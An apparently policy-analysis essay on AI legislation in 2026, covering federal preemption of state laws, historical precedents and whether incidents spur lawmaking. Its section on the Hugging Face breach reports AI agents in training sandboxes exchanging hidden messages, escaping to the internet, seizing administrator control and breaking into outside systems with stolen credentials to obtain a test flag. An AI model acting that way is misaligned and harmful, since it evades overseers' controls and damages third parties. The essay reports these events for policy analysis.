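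The Montreal Protocol shows that early rules need not lock in mistakes. The first version was too weak, but it gave governments a list of controlled chemicals, a forum and a voting rule, which made later cuts much easier. An AI treaty or statute could copy this by letting a vote tighten existing duties quickly while requiring full ratification or legislation to regulate something new.

But AI lacks several of the conditions that helped governments regulate CFCs. Governments could count CFCs in tonnes and scientists could estimate how much ozone each tonne destroyed, but nobody can say how much danger another 10²⁵ calculations in a training run adds. CFCs also stayed the same during the negotiations, whereas a training run of a given size produces a more capable model every year. Chemical companies opposed regulation less because they had substitutes to sell, but AI developers have no safe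 substitute that would earn as much as a frontier model.

Checking compliance is also harder for AI than for CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and later traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China. Illegal production left evidence in the air that any country could measure. A secret training run leaves nothing comparable, although it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it and paid poorer countries to comply, and the leading AI powers have agreed on neither measure.

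### Preemption

If Congress overrides state AI laws, it could stop anyone else from correcting its mistakes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this restriction is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

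This federal ceiling would be harmful if Congress got the rules wrong and didn't fix them promptly. For example, if models below the federal compute threshold became dangerous, California could not require audits for them while Congress worked on a new law. The July text also doesn't make the ban on state rules depend on the federal duties surviving in court. If judges struck down the disclosure duties on free-speech grounds, the ban might remain, leaving developers with no federal or state disclosure rules.

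The technology industry's case for a single AI rulebook is stronger than its savings estimate suggests. CCIA, an industry group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about faster adoption. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a more convincing example from CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, who said at a panel on 1 December that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Small companies would find such conflicts especially expensive.

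A draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, before the FRONTIER Act, would have ended preemption after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This sunset clause would favour the states, because they would regain their powers if Congress did nothing, and that would give the industry a reason to negotiate a better federal law. But 203 state lawmakers opposed even a three-year freeze, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, says "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is hardly an exaggeration if capabilities double every four months.

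On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so that it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had published only a summary by early December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on. Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, would also reject a ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

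A federal floor would let states add stricter rules if the federal rule proved too weak. Weak rules are the more dangerous mistake if AI keeps improving quickly. But a floor would not correct a state rule that proved too strict. Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so one state's overly strict rule could in practice apply nationwide, and Congress would have to pass another law to remove it.

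Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective". California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents but only 24 hours for the most urgent, while the FRONTIER Act's deadline is always 72 hours. California's deadline is therefore stricter only for the most urgent incidents. A court could keep the 24-hour rule and discard the 15-day rule, but the statute should specify whether judges should compare whole laws or individual duties.

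In 1967, Congress barred states from setting their own pollution standards for new cars but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones. Other states may now copy California's standards but not write their own, so manufacturers face at most two sets. Politics can still disrupt this compromise, as when Congress revoked several of California's permissions in 2025. Even so, a similar rule for AI would let one state test a stricter duty without creating 50 versions of it. That seems better than either permanently barring states from exceeding federal rules or letting every state exceed them in its own way.

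### Evidence that would settle it

The record so far is too mixed to support a general claim that early laws lock in mistakes. The EU amended its timetable in eight months and Colorado replaced its law in two years, while Congress has left the email rule in place for 40 years. Researchers could build a much larger sample of technology laws and record when officials first documented a fault, when somebody corrected it, and whether the correction tightened or loosened the rule. They should compare thresholds that an agency could change with those that needed a new statute. If agencies corrected similar faults several years sooner, there would be a strong case for delegating thresholds to them.

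The direction of the changes matters as much as their speed. Both the Colorado rewrite and the main change in the Omnibus gave companies relief before the duties began. If most corrections follow this pattern, legislators should worry less that strict early rules will last for ever and more that they will never take effect.

Two deadlines in 2027 will help show whether early AI rules can be corrected. If the standards are ready and the EU's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, the Omnibus will look like a sensible correction, but a second postponement would suggest that lawmakers are yielding to pressure. California's technology department is due to make its first recommendations by January 2027, and the legislature's response will show whether a review can lead to a new definition. If a regulator lowered a compute threshold because smaller models had become dangerous, that would be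 especially strong evidence that rules can be corrected, since companies would be unlikely to ask for that change.

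## Do incidents lead governments to act?

Waiting for evidence and planning to tighten rules later both make sense only if governments act once they have the evidence. American officials had several clear warnings about AI in 2026, but by early December they had responded mostly with voluntary agreements and bills.

### From Mythos to the June order

In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By early May the same administration was considering a rule that would make developers get government clearance before releasing some models. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the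 Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The voluntary order that President Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

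Two months is quick for a government to act, especially when nobody had yet been hurt. In February the administration was fighting even disclosure rules, but a demonstration of what a model could do led it to act. Developers could still ignore the order, though. The only binding measure that followed, the Fable 5 order ten days later, relied on export law and lasted 18 days.

### The Hugging Face breach

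The July breach gave governments a real attack to respond to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May. The company was using sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to train several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access but could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own servers. That day an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that OpenAI had set to work separately were soon using the store to exchange messages.

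On 26 May an agent got onto the internet by making Artifactory send requests for it. In late May an OpenAI team noticed the messages between agents and some of the forbidden internet access, but the managers who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating. A month later, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. On 4 July they overloaded it and it stopped working.

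OpenAI's security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the message board. The company then restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, with messages hidden in folder names.

The test behind the breach, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Stuck agents began to look for answers elsewhere. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. It found nothing useful there, but the application became a base for later attacks.

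The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had accidentally left public. On 11 July agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. By 12 July they had taken more credentials from machines in four regions. The attack continued after one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized".

The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they kept searching for an acceptable way to obtain it because they had read online that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

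Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they took over a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day finally led the company to start shutting the tests down. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

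OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. More than seven weeks passed between the first sightings in late May and the alert on 19 July. If a company can overlook evidence in its own logs for that long, a government that depends on the company's reports will often take even longer to notice it.

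### Later disclosures

The public learned the rest in stages. A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the missed signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster.

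The Medicare breach and OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations came later, and each disclosure made it harder to treat what happened in July as a freak event. But OpenAI largely decided when to release the information, which weakens any plan that relies on incidents to trigger a public response.

### What governments did next

The FRONTIER Act did not result from the breach, although it reached the House two days after OpenAI's admission. Its sponsors had released a 269-page draft on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft up because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Jay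 Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The text of the AI Kill Switch Act was also written before news of the breach became public.

In mid-September Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax", and several Republican senators said their weekly policy lunch had not discussed regulation in depth, Roll Call reported. The next day the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who should pay when data centres need power grid upgrades, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the bill, which would only have required state regulators to consider new rules. Still, the House showed it could act on AI when the harm was higher electricity costs, which voters notice much more readily than a break-in at a software company.

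On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that sets out four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the monitoring should stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, so the accord addresses what happened in July. But the accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time", and the firm's summary mentions no duty to report incidents or tell victims.

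President Biden got similar promises from AI companies in 2023. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February). Nothing published by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

California went further in September, with binding laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, though they don't cover what agents may do. California legislators must normally introduce bills by February, so the laws were probably under way before the breach too.

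| Event | Response | Delay | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April | Executive order on testing, 2 June | About two months | Voluntary |
| OpenAI admits its role in the Hugging Face breach, 21 July | FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Two days, from a draft seven weeks old | Bill |
| The same | California's auditor laws, September | Six to ten weeks | Binding in California |
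| The same | White House accord, 29 September | Ten weeks | Voluntary |
| The same | New federal duties for AI developers | None after 19 weeks, on 4 December | None |
| Press reports about Megaspeed, 29 October | Commerce Department sanctions, 23 November | 25 days | Binding |

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, faced allegations that it had helped China get restricted Nvidia chips. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The US Commerce Department had already investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department, Lau and colleagues note. Within 25 days of the report, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to buy controlled American goods.

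The department already had this power, and the scandal gave it a reason to act. No federal agency had a comparable power designed for AI agents that break out of a company's tests. Existing law therefore explains some of the difference in speed, though the federal government also responds more readily to suspected spying for China than to a software breach.

### The midterms and the state of Congress

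In the November midterms Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring reports that in one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two very different issues. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests much of the anger was about electricity, water and land.

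Some newer bills respond to the breaches. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, and Lori Trahan has another. Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

By 4 December Congress had passed none of this. AP found no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, on preemption, or on whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel that would take work from them. More than two dozen members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and brief Congress. Its briefings could help legislators understand the next breach, but a caucus cannot compel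 a company to hand over its records.

The old Congress had little time left. The government would shut down on 11 December if Congress did not agree on spending, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, but there was no similar bill to which rules for frontier developers could be added.

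### Drug laws and the financial crisis

Nineteen weeks is not long by the standards of earlier disasters. In the autumn of 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety because the law did not require it. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

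President Roosevelt signed a new drug law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths came to light. Reformers had been trying to pass a version of it since 1933. The disaster ended the delay and added a requirement that companies give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug. OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act would treat a missed review deadline in much the same way.

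Congress removed that default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. Few Americans knew about this until *The Washington Post* told her story in July 1962.

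Less than three months later, President Kennedy signed amendments that made companies wait for the FDA's approval and prove that their drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a drug bill the year before, largely because he thought medicines cost too much. Congress dropped his main proposals on prices. It kept the requirement to prove effectiveness, although thalidomide's problem was its safety.

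The response to the financial crisis took longer. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act 22 months later. Several agencies already supervised banks and markets, and some of the Act's ideas were years old, but nobody had a complete draft when Lehman failed. The Act required agencies to write nearly 400 rules. Five years later, they had finished just over 60%.

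| Case | Delay from shock to law | Was there already a draft? | Was there already an agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 8 months | Yes, since 1933 | Yes, with weak powers |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Under 11 months from the German withdrawal; under 3 from the *Post* story | Yes, since 1961 | Yes, with power to review new drugs |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | 22 months | Only in parts | Yes, several |
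| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No federal law after 19 weeks | Yes, since June | Yes, but with no authority over developers |

These cases suggest that governments legislate faster when a draft already exists, as one does for AI. But even eight months may be too long for AI, let alone 22. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, a dangerous capability would grow about 45-fold in 22 months.

### Focusing events

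Political scientists call such shocks "focusing events". John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that a government changes course when three things coincide: a problem that people recognise, a proposal that experts have already developed, and a favourable political mood. This opens a "policy window", which can close quickly. A disaster can help open the window but rarely does so alone, and advocates usually respond to it with solutions they had already prepared. The FRONTIER Act fits this account well. Obernolte and Trahan had the proposal in June, the breach gave them a clearer problem in July, and the political mood did not shift much until November.

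Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or capable of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. The Hugging Face breach meets only part of this definition. It was sudden and rare, but it did little visible damage, its direct victims were technology companies, and the details took more than a month to come out.

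The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in March 1989 fully met the definition. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability since the 1970s, partly over preemption, or whether federal law should displace stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the wreck and let the states keep their stricter rules. Preemption is also holding up AI legislation, and Trahan's latest proposal would settle it the same way. The breach has not yet put as much pressure on her opponents to give in.

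### The cases that produced no law

The drug and banking cases are famous because laws followed, so relying on them exaggerates how often incidents lead to laws. Suppose 50 alarming incidents lead to five laws. Someone who studies only the five laws will find that an incident preceded each one, even though 90% of the incidents led to no law. After hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general law on data security. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate, and Congress did not pass a major gun law until 2022.

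A better precedent for the Hugging Face breach is the ransomware attack of May 2021 that shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The Transportation Security Administration already had authority over pipelines, and within three weeks it ordered their operators to report cyberattacks. Congress took ten months to pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure more generally. That law still needed a detailed rule from CISA, which missed its deadline in October 2025. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, the Colonial attack had also left drivers queuing for petrol.

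### The danger of hasty law

Some people fear instead that a shock will lead governments to do too much. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects the spread of human-level AI to make governments open to drastic measures, some prudent and some potentially disastrous. Officials would face alarms about many different things at once and struggle to tell which mattered. A shock might also come too late for a government to build the capacity it needs. Leicht is writing about a much larger upheaval than one breach, but this last point, which Winter and Bullock share, applies to smaller shocks too.

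There is good evidence for the worry that crises can produce bad laws. Days after Lehman failed, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy troubled assets, which would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress added oversight and court review before passing the bailout two weeks later. The USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001. The Justice Department had wanted many of those powers for years, so preparing drafts in advance can speed up bad laws as well as good ones.

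Laws passed in response to a crisis can also be too broad in ways that take years to show. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments had cut the number of new medicines by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Other researchers dispute this, partly because the decline had begun before 1962.

In 2026 the executive branch acted hastily, shutting down Fable 5 with a letter, while Congress passed nothing. The bill to ban superintelligence is the kind of sweeping measure we would expect after a shock if Leicht is right, but it has little support so far. That could change if an incident kills people, which is one more reason to write moderate rules beforehand.

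### What the next Congress could show

When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming that every Democrat agrees and every member votes. So a failure to pass binding rules in 2027 would not prove that incidents have no effect, since one determined opponent can block a law that most legislators support. A large bipartisan vote followed by a veto would suggest that incidents had more effect on legislators than a bill that never left committee would.

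Congress would have to act by about the end of March 2027 to match the pace of the 1938 drug law, or by May 2028 to match that of Dodd–Frank. Another serious breach may well happen before then, which would make it hard to tell which incident had persuaded people.

The text of a law may show more than its date about whether legislators learned from an incident. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland distinguishes between passing a law after an event and learning from it. If Congress passes the June proposals almost unchanged, the breach will have helped their sponsors find votes. There would be much better evidence that legislators had studied what went wrong in July if the law included a duty to notify victims, a requirement to search agents' logs for break-ins, or a rule that activity no longer counts as a test once an agent reaches someone else's computers.
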